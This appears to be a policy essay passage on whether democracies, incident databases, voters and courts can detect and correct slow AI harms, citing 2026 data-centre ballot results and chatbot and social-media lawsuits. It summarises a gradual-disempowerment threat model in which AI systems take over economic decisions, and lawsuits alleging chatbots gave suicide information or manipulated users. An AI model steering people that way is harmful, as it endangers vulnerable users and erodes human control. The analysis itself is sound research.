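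AI adoption is hard to measure well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A record that a firm "uses AI" could therefore mean anything from occasional to constant use.

The right remedy also depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because firms can learn to supervise beginners remotely, but they think more dramatic policies would be necessary if AI were the main driver. A government could sometimes act before the cause is known. For example, subsidising apprenticeships would help young workers whatever the cause, though the subsidy might have to grow every year if AI kept reducing the value of a beginner's work.

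Brynjolfsson's group detected the pattern fairly quickly, first publishing it in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. But its cause was still disputed at the end of 2026, and that delay counts towards the correction lag. This was also a favourable case, because payroll firms record jobs every month and many economists study them. There are no comparable records of how well people reason or how much they trust one another, so such harms would probably take longer to detect and much longer to trace.

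KERA News (2026), which carried the same NPR story, reports a ZipRecruiter survey in which 47 per cent of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. They may well be right, but they reached that view before economists had agreed on the cause.

### Why incident databases miss trends

Aviation authorities collect reports of accidents and near misses so that the whole industry can learn from them, and several organisations have tried to do the same for AI. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors check that the report describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, group reports of the same event, and give each event a number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor, whose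 software searches the world's news for likely incidents and sorts the articles into events.

The AI Incident Database passed 1,000 numbered incidents in 2025, and the OECD's monitor adds hundreds in a typical month. The totals differ because the two organisations collect and group articles differently. Neither total measures how often AI does harm. If newspapers lose interest in a type of failure, its count falls even if the failures continue. The databases also don't record how many times people used AI without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

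A harm normally enters such a database only if someone has reported a specific event. A report that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice can include a date, a product and a victim, but a 19 per cent gap in employment that opens over three and a half years has none of these. The ministry's wrongful refusals might produce one entry if a newspaper wrote about a particular claimant, but a refusal rate that rises by half a percentage point a year would produce none.

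Looser definitions of an incident help only a little. The OECD's definition already includes a "series of events", which could describe many slow harms. But someone still has to notice that the events are connected, which usually requires a baseline from before the change. Incident databases are useful for finding repeated faults in products, but to detect trends, societies need regular measurements of the same thing, such as payroll records, court statistics or school tests.

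### Evidence that only companies hold

Much of the evidence about young workers comes from private companies. The payroll company ADP supplied records to the Stanford team under an agreement that forbids publishing them. ADP also removes the firms' identities, so the team could not match the payrolls to data on which firms use AI. Anyone can download the team's monthly results by occupation, but other economists need their own agreement to check those results against the original records.

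AI companies have logs of what people ask AI systems to do, information that payroll records lack. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by task. The index distinguishes uses that hand a task over to AI from uses that help a person do it. Where people mostly handed tasks over, employment of young workers was lower by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of such use. There was no comparable loss where AI mostly helped. This is the team's most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the gap.

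The index also depends on Anthropic, which chose to publish it and could stop at any time. It covers only Anthropic's customers, whose habits may differ from other people's, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the data.

Outsiders may have even less evidence about slow harms to individuals. Researchers could use chat logs to check whether someone consults a chatbot about more and more decisions over a year, or whether users' preference for flattering chatbots gradually makes them more certain of mistaken beliefs. Without the logs, they can run an experiment for a few weeks or ask people to recall their habits. Companies have good reasons to protect private conversations, but they also have a commercial reason not to look for such patterns, since a company that finds one may have to explain what it did about it.

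### When growth hides the harm

Some harms may escape notice because the usual indicators improve as the harms grow. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case they call relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off and may even grow richer while losing influence over the economy. AI systems do more of the work and make more of the decisions about what to buy, build and invest in. Output rises quickly, governments or shareholdings support people's incomes, and the economy looks healthy.

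Simple arithmetic shows how wages can rise even as labour's share of output collapses. If Y is a country's output and s is the share that goes to workers, total wages are

W = s × Y.

Suppose output triples from 100 to 300 while workers' share of it halves from 60 to 30 per cent. Total wages still rise by half, from 60 to 90. They keep rising as long as output grows by a larger factor than workers' share shrinks. A government that tracked output and average pay would see both at record highs.

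The share matters because workers' bargaining power depends on it, and because a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies can more easily ignore workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could eventually struggle to afford land or energy if AI-run businesses outbid them. The harm would then be obvious, but people would already have lost much of the influence they needed to reverse it.

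The masking is only partial, since statistical agencies already publish labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues report that it stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, so economists would notice a fall to 40 per cent. But they might blame monopolies or foreign trade, and repeat the dispute over young workers on a larger scale. A lower share also wouldn't prove that people have lost influence, because they could still exercise it as voters and owners of capital. The proportion of important economic decisions that people still make themselves is closer to what the hypothesis is about, but no official statistic measures it.

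Relative disempowerment is possible, but no one has yet measured it as a trend. The possibility is a reason to doubt that voters would object to gradual harms, since they rarely punish a government for an economic boom.

### Can societies build better instruments?

People who trust in correction can reply that societies can build better instruments than the ones they have now. Governments created national accounts and regular unemployment surveys only after deciding they needed them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a first-rate policy goal. The main tools would be surveys, incident reports, disclosure duties and access to company data for researchers.

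Surveys can give early warning, because employers usually plan to reduce hiring before the drop appears in payroll records. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. However, managers could be wrong about the cause, or could find AI a more convenient explanation than weak sales.

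Rost and Stephany therefore added an experiment. They asked some managers, chosen at random, to imagine that their firm needed more capacity for standardised work, and the others to imagine that it needed more for work requiring judgement. The second group was less willing to use AI in place of a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Because the groups were random, Rost and Stephany could attribute the difference to the type of task, although the decision was imaginary. Governments could cheaply repeat a survey like this every year and check the answers against hiring records.

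The reporting rules in force in 2026 are mostly designed to catch incidents rather than gradual harms. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The last category could include discrimination that builds up over years, if somebody first connects it to a malfunction. It would not include a fall in junior hiring, because the software works as intended and an employer who hires fewer beginners breaks no such law.

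California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. That definition leaves out gradual harms, however large they become.

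The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering slow harms. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess every year whether they contribute to systemic risks, including damage to public debate, elections and mental well-being. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study those risks. These duties apply to an AI chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine under the Act, and they depend on regulators enforcing them. Still, they show that lawmakers can write disclosure rules for harms that have no specific date or single responsible party.

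Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its mass-layoff reporting form whether AI or other automation played a part. This is an easy way to gather evidence on what caused the layoffs, though employers may prefer not to disclose AI's role. It would also miss most of the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because firms do not have to report the graduates they decide not to hire.

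## Do voters and journalists respond to slow harms?

The best historical evidence that voters and journalists can prevent a catastrophe concerns famine. The economist Amartya Sen claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports the first signs of starvation, which a distant government might otherwise miss or deny. Ministers who face an opposition and an election risk losing office if they ignore those reports. They can usually act in time because prevention is fairly cheap. A famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of a country's people. Most of those threatened have lost the income they used to buy food, so a government can often save them by paying them to dig wells or build roads.

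Sen mainly compares China and India. Between 1958 and 1961 a famine in China killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials had exaggerated the harvests, no newspaper could contradict them, and the government kept its disastrous farm policies for three years. India lost two to three million people in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, but has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, despite severe droughts. When harvests failed in the state of Maharashtra in 1973, the authorities gave work to about five million people.

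Sen's rule may have exceptions. Hunger killed at least several hundred people in Malawi in 2002, under an elected government. Sen's defenders can reply that Malawi's democracy was not functioning well, but if every famine counts as proof that a democracy was not functioning well, no famine could disprove the rule.

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, compared how the governments of 16 large Indian states responded between 1958 and 1992 when food production fell or floods damaged crops. The states share a constitution but differ in how many people read newspapers and how closely parties compete. Governments distributed more food and spent more on relief where elections held them more firmly to account and where newspaper circulation was higher, especially that of regional-language papers. In a state with median circulation, a 10 per cent fall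 in food production was associated with a rise of about 1 per cent in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was about 2.3 per cent.

States where many people read newspapers may also have had better officials, so readership may not fully explain their faster response. Still, the study is good evidence that governments respond faster to informed voters, which is a reason to care whether AI reduces newspapers' revenue. But bad harvests and floods are sudden, and the study does not show how governments respond to chronic hunger.

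### Chronic hunger

Sen and the economist Jean Drèze argued in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's elections and newspapers had prevented famine but had done much less about ordinary undernourishment and disease. They calculated that about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year in the mid-1980s if India had had China's lower death rate. Over eight years that comes to about 31 million deaths, roughly as many as in China's famine. The press that made starvation a national scandal rarely treated these deaths as news, because they happened every year.

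Chronic hunger closely resembles a gradual harm because it does not happen on a particular date, it hurts people with little influence, and it has many causes. One difference is that chronic hunger already existed when Indian democracy began, whereas a growing harm at least gives journalists a change to report.

The institutions had some success. The share of Indian children under five who were stunted (too short for their age, usually from poor nutrition) fell from about 48 per cent in 2005 and 2006 to about 36 per cent in a survey that ended in 2021. Progress was much faster in Kerala, a poor state with high literacy and strong popular movements, where voters had made health care a political issue. Democracies can therefore correct slow harms, but India took decades to reduce this one, even though doctors could measure it and already knew the remedies.

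### What makes the news and what wins votes

Part of the problem is which events news editors choose to cover. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg checked which of about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002 were reported by American television networks and which received US government relief. They estimate that about 40,000 people must die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person.

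News coverage also affected which disasters received relief. Eisensee and Strömberg studied this using big events such as the Olympic Games, which push disasters off the news but don't affect how badly the victims need aid. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving relief.

These disasters were foreign, and American editors would probably pay more attention to a slow harm that affected their own audience. But incident databases built from news reports have the same bias.

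Voters have a similar bias. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. This is a problem for the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor prescribe, because a government that funded early warning systems and expert staff would bear the cost now and might get no credit for preventing harm.

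### Forty-one votes on data centres

Going by this research, voters should respond strongly to AI harms they can see in a particular place and weakly to those that build up out of sight. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Much of the campaigning about AI concerned data centres, the warehouses of servers that run AI systems. These use a lot of electricity and often water.

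Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres that day, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia:

| Result | Type of measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a limit or a statement of opposition | Full ban | 5 |
| | Partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 |
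| | Six-month moratorium (a temporary ban) | 3 |
| | New zoning rules | 2 |
| | Requirement for a public vote on big projects | 2 |
| | Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Voters rejected a proposal that favoured data centres | Non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| | Rezoning or a new permitted land use | 5 |
| | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
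| Voters rejected a limit | Stricter review of large developments | 1 |

Only 20 of the measures behind the "40 of 41" figure imposed a ban or a moratorium, and nine of the 40 had no legal force. Twenty-one of the 41 were in Ohio, so the result is less representative of the country than it sounds. Many measures were also narrow. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that several apply only to data centers above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts of power demand, and that state law often protects projects already approved.

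Other totals differ because people counted different things, but the industry won once in each of the counts described here. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reports 46 of 47 votes going against data centres, after adding six from earlier in the year that all went against them. The polling firm Redbud Consulting found that restrictions won 44 of the 45 contests with a complete count, according to the Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Redbud found eight measures in Maine and four in Kansas, while Ballotpedia listed four in Maine and three in Kansas.

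That exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large projects. The mayor objected to treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The industry had a second success on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

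### How much did the issue matter?

On the same day, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans. It is unclear whether AI had much to do with this. In an NBC exit poll reported by the Free Press Journal, 56 per cent of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Associated Press, using its own survey, found that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. About three quarters opposed a new data centre in their community, but only about a quarter called the subject "crucial" to their vote, far fewer than said the same of corruption or the cost of living.

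These findings are compatible. NBC's 56 per cent combines two answers, "crucial" and "major", which a voter can give about many issues at once. AI ranks low when people must choose between issues. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1 per cent of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they came tenth out of eleven. AI also came last in several of NBC's exit polls.

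Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 48 per cent of opponents planned to vote for the Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25 per cent for the Republican, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but it does not show that data centres changed anybody's vote. Some people may have adopted their candidate's opinion, and opponents may also have been angrier about electricity bills, which Democrats campaigned on heavily.

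Politicians acted as though they could lose their jobs over data centres. The Associated Press reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning them, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed any moratorium on construction, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won. An issue can therefore change policy even if few voters rank it first, as long as candidates on both sides expect to lose votes over it.

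### The governor who changed his mind twice

The clearest case is Texas, whose Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had courted the data centre industry for a decade. In 2015 he signed a law that exempted large data centres from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". His position changed in 2026, as rural communities protested about water and power (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). In June he called for an end to the tax break. In August he ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join the state's electricity grid and paused approvals for large new ones to power up. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the reviews were complete.

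Fear of losing office led a Texas government that favoured the data centre industry to announce an audit and a pause before the election. Critics quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) thought the governor had done too little, because his plan had no clear timetable or enforcement and left out most medium-sized projects. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the audit an attempt to protect his election chances and predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as the election ended.

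Hinojosa beat Abbott on 3 November. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and the agency resumed issuing permits. Abbott had told the agency to wait until the operator completed its review, but the full findings were not due until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. One of the first approvals went to a gas-fired power plant for a data centre that SpaceX plans to build. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports that developers hurried to get permits before Hinojosa took office in January.

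The pause was a response but not a correction, because it changed nothing permanently. A promise that lasts three months does almost nothing about a harm that takes ten years to build up. The pause also shows how electoral pressure can disappear. After Abbott lost, he had no election left to fear and could cancel an executive order as easily as he had issued it, whereas a law would have survived his defeat.

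Outside scrutiny worked better. In October the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that the agency's automated filing system was still approving some construction permits. The agency suspended 17 of them and switched to paper applications. The groups gave the sort of early warning that Sen expected from the press, but they depended on a clear order and a public list of permits that anyone could check against that order.

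### What the AI money bought

AI investors and companies spent heavily on the election through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals for the two main networks. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million.

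Their records are weak evidence of whether the money worked. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many had safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Races that either party could have won are a better test. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that committees funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. However, much of that money came from crypto firms, and most candidates with Republican backing were running against a strong national swing.

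South Carolina was the most expensive defeat for Leading the Future's side. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that a committee closely linked to the group put $4.8 million into Republican Darline Graham's Senate campaign. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

The industry did better in a June primary in Manhattan, where far fewer people vote. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law regulating AI, sought the Democratic nomination for Congress and lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His loss looks like a warning to any legislator who regulates AI before voters demand it, though a lack of money on his side can't explain the result.

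Win rates also wouldn't measure how money affects what candidates propose. A legislator who expects a bill to provoke an $8 million campaign against her may never introduce it. That effect should be weakest on subjects that anger voters, such as data centres, and strongest on slow harms that few voters have noticed. Rivalry between the two networks may not help much with slow harms. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI that get most of their money from the technology industry, and neither has an obvious reason to campaign about firms replacing junior staff with AI.

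### Were voters correcting AI or its buildings?

On one reading, the votes concerned the visible local costs of large industrial sites. The August survey in The Conversation asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as draining local water | 28% |
| Lower quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
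| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The three reasons about the sites themselves add up to 53 per cent, about four times the share that distrusted AI, though this total may count some people more than once. None of the four reasons is about jobs, public knowledge or who controls the government. The ballot measures fit this pattern, since they limit megawatts, acres and gallons. One organiser in Conneaut, Ohio, told WVXU (*Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026) that his group did not want any development on viable farmland, an objection that would also apply to a car factory.

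Cato similarly says that AI was on many voters' minds but did not decide most of their votes, because they cared mainly about the economy. It also thinks local communities should decide whether to accept data centres, even when they reject them, and objects to Senator Bernie Sanders using the local votes to argue for a national ban. Cato generally favours light regulation, but the polls support its main point.

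The other reading is that people voted against data centres because they are the one part of AI that a town can refuse. Ohio voters could not vote on whether banks should replace trainees with software. By election day, two thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, and a strategist quoted in The Free Press Journal thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. If this reading is right, voters directed a general unease about a diffuse harm at a visible target, which fits Jedlička's view that public blame matters more politically than proof of the cause.

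When the survey let people explain their vote in their own words, only 13 per cent said it was about AI, which is evidence against the stronger version of this reading. Distrust of AI probably made the protests larger without being their main cause.

Electricity bills are a partial exception. Critics say that data centres collectively raise household prices by increasing demand on a shared grid. If they are right, this is a structural harm, since prices can rise without any single data centre being responsible. Voters linked the increase to the industry and demanded that developers pay. They could do so because they see the amount on their bill every month, and because the suspected causes are buildings they can see.

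The choice of target matters because a remedy for local harms does little about AI's wider effects. If a town near Columbus bans data centres, it protects its water and quiet, but a law firm there can still do its junior work with AI that runs on servers in Virginia or Malaysia. Only broad limits would change that, by making computing power scarcer and more expensive across the market. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of planned US capacity. A delay on that scale might postpone the point at which some gradual harms become irreversible, but only as a side effect, and the delay would end when the moratoria did.

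### Since the election

The industry responded within days. OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Infrastructure for America, which represents data-centre developers, issued a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven promises, all about the sites and their neighbours, including paying for their own power, using little water and creating local jobs. A lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told WVXU that he hoped to work with Ohio's towns to remove the bans. According to International Business Times, OpenAI also planned to rename data centres "AI compute campuses".

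Some of this could reduce real harms, especially if states turn the promises into law. But developers can avoid the new limits by moving projects to states with fewer restrictions. Politico expects the largest companies to consider this, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. The National Law Review points out that existing data centres become more valuable when new ones are hard to build, so the restrictions may enrich some of the firms that voters were angry with.

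By early December most of the winners had not yet taken office, so most of what they had produced was plans. Of the 34 winning governors in races the Associated Press had called, 32 supported tighter rules for data centres and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. In Texas, Hinojosa takes over on 19 January and can replace Abbott's orders at once. She has said she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Only the legislature can end the tax break, which 23 senators from both parties support doing. Bills passed in the spring would normally take effect on 1 September 2027, more than a year after Abbott called for the change.

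New Mexico moved furthest. When four Democratic legislators proposed a statewide moratorium on data centres in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that by December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day, and legislators were drafting a moratorium that might last 18 months. Those who changed their minds include Nathan Small, an early supporter of the state's largest data-centre project. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four legislators behind the July proposal, suspects that House leaders who backed the project now support a pause to weaken the rules that follow it.

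Opponents of a $17 billion data centre in Coweta County, Georgia, collected more than 11,000 signatures and forced a referendum, set for 12 January, that could also ban all other data centres in the county. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026) calls this a last resort that other communities could copy, though they would need many signatures.

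Congress is the only one of these bodies that could regulate AI itself across the country. Its new members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state laws on AI. Democrats say they will begin with hearings and subpoenas, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has publicly backed a national moratorium on data centres. But Trump strongly supports the industry and can veto any bill. A federal law that he opposes will have to wait until after he leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or two thirds of each house vote to override him.

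## Can courts and regulators correct harms that build up slowly?

Courts can act without waiting for an election or a majority in Congress, but only after somebody brings a case. A civil court generally needs an injured claimant, a defendant to hold responsible, proof that the defendant caused the injury, and a remedy it can order. The family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot can often meet all four requirements, but a society whose members slowly stop trusting what they read and hear may not meet any of them.

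### What a court needs

To sue in a US federal court, a claimant must have suffered an injury that is concrete and particular to them. Parents whose child died after months of conversation with a chatbot clearly meet this test. A loss of public trust hurts almost everyone a little, and federal judges usually refuse to hear such "generalised grievances" on the grounds that voters should take them to their representatives. A politician could still sue over a fabricated video that damaged her reputation, but winning would deal only with that video.

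The defendant is also easier to find in the teenager's case, because the family knows which product he used and who made it. A fall in public trust, by contrast, might result from dozens of companies selling tools that generate text and video, millions of people posting the results, and platforms spreading them. Each could truthfully say that trust would have fallen without its contribution. Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite this problem. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, sue manufacturers for damages in proportion to each company's market share, because nobody could tell which company had made which pills. But scientists had already linked DES to the women's illness, and nobody has shown a comparable link between AI and public trust.

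Causation is difficult for any harm that shows up mainly in statistics. A claimant must usually prove her case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Suppose that 10 per cent of teenagers would suffer from depression without a certain app, and 13 per cent do with it. If r₀ is the first rate and r₁ the second, the chance that the app caused a particular user's depression is roughly

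(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (13 − 10) / 13 ≈ 23 per cent.

If an app caused 30,000 extra cases of depression among a million teenage users, no single user could win a lawsuit on the statistics alone. She would also need evidence about herself, such as a therapist's testimony or her own messages. When the harm is to public trust, even the statistics are hard to interpret. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 34 per cent in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who blames AI for a later fall has to separate its effect from that older trend.

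Finally, a court cannot order people to trust one another, although it can make a chatbot company compensate a family or change how its product responds to suicidal users.

### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. That October she sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging that he had become obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

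Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI four months later. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and gave their son information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers. OpenAI mainly disputes causation. It replied that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

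Families in these cases have unusually good evidence, because a chatbot keeps a written record of what it told the user. The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. But the record can also help the company. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, as Orlins acknowledges in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*.

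Many more families have sued since. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut to continue alongside a related case, which a California court had joined with a dozen others (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In October the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months. They want damages, and restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). Two other claimants say that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they developed psychosis (IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026)).

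The alleged injuries built up over weeks or months, so courts are at least willing to consider gradual harm to one person. But each case ended in a death or a diagnosis. A user who became slightly lonelier, or slightly more certain of mistaken beliefs, would have little evidence of harm to show a judge, even if millions of others had changed in the same way.

### The social media trials

The trials over social media addiction are a better test of whether courts can correct slow harms, because the alleged injuries took years to develop and thousands of people claim to have suffered them. When there are this many claims, courts try a few first so that both sides can judge what the rest are worth.

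Kaley, aged 20, was the first claimant to reach a jury. She testified that she had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine, and said her anxiety and depression began at ten (The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*). She sued in 2023, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the companies had blamed her family history, problems at home and school, and learning disabilities.

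The jury had to find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm to Kaley, a test that allows for other causes. The trial judge refused the companies a new trial, and both have appealed (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

The appeals may depend partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers tried to avoid it by attacking the design of the apps, such as autoplaying videos, rather than particular posts. In a separate group of cases, a federal appeals court said in August that companies can use Section 230 as a defence against liability but can still be sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker probably has a weaker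 claim to this protection.

The largest result came from state governments. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, a group of attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. Meta settled with nearly every state on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes these changes:

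- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless someone changes the default
- no public count of "likes" on minors' posts
- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised
- an independent auditor, who has wide access to information and may speak to the attorneys general.

This counts as a correction, although nobody yet knows how much it will improve teenagers' health. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford University, told NPR that some of the changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation. The payments were less of a burden on Meta. They average $1.7 billion a year, and Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

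A lawsuit against one company can remove a structural harm only if the company's rivals change too. If Instagram limits teenagers to two hours a day, they may spend a third hour on TikTok, which the settlement cannot bind. The states therefore included an incentive in the settlement. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, Meta's default limit falls to one hour and its payments rise.

The second Los Angeles case was due to go ahead against Snap alone, because the two teenagers had settled with the other companies by the end of October (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, The Korea Times, 2026). The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies. Some of the remaining claimants have had less success. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims from four other districts (Curley, *Calif.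 Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, 2026). Two weeks later New York's highest court ruled that Meta, Google and other companies need not face claims over the 2022 Buffalo shooting, in which a racist gunman killed ten people (Eslinger, *Meta, Google Beat Liability Claims Over NY Mass Shooting*, 2026). Anyone who tried to hold an AI company responsible for political violence or distrust would face a similar problem, since much of that harm also happens through other people's choices.

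### Suing without an injured person

Consumer protection laws can remove the need for an individual victim. New Mexico sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had obtained data from roughly 87 million profiles and used it for political advertising in 2016. In September 2026 a jury found that the company had misled the public about privacy. Jurors accepted the state's argument that Facebook had deceived all 2.1 million New Mexicans, and counted more than 43 million violations over several sets of statements. At the $5,000 per violation that state law allows, the penalty came to $219.5 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion (Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'*).

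Meta objects that the jury never found that any New Mexican had heard the statements or been harmed by them, and it expects to win on appeal. If the verdict stands, states will have a powerful tool against diffuse harms, because they will be able to punish a company for misleading a whole population without showing that any particular person was harmed.

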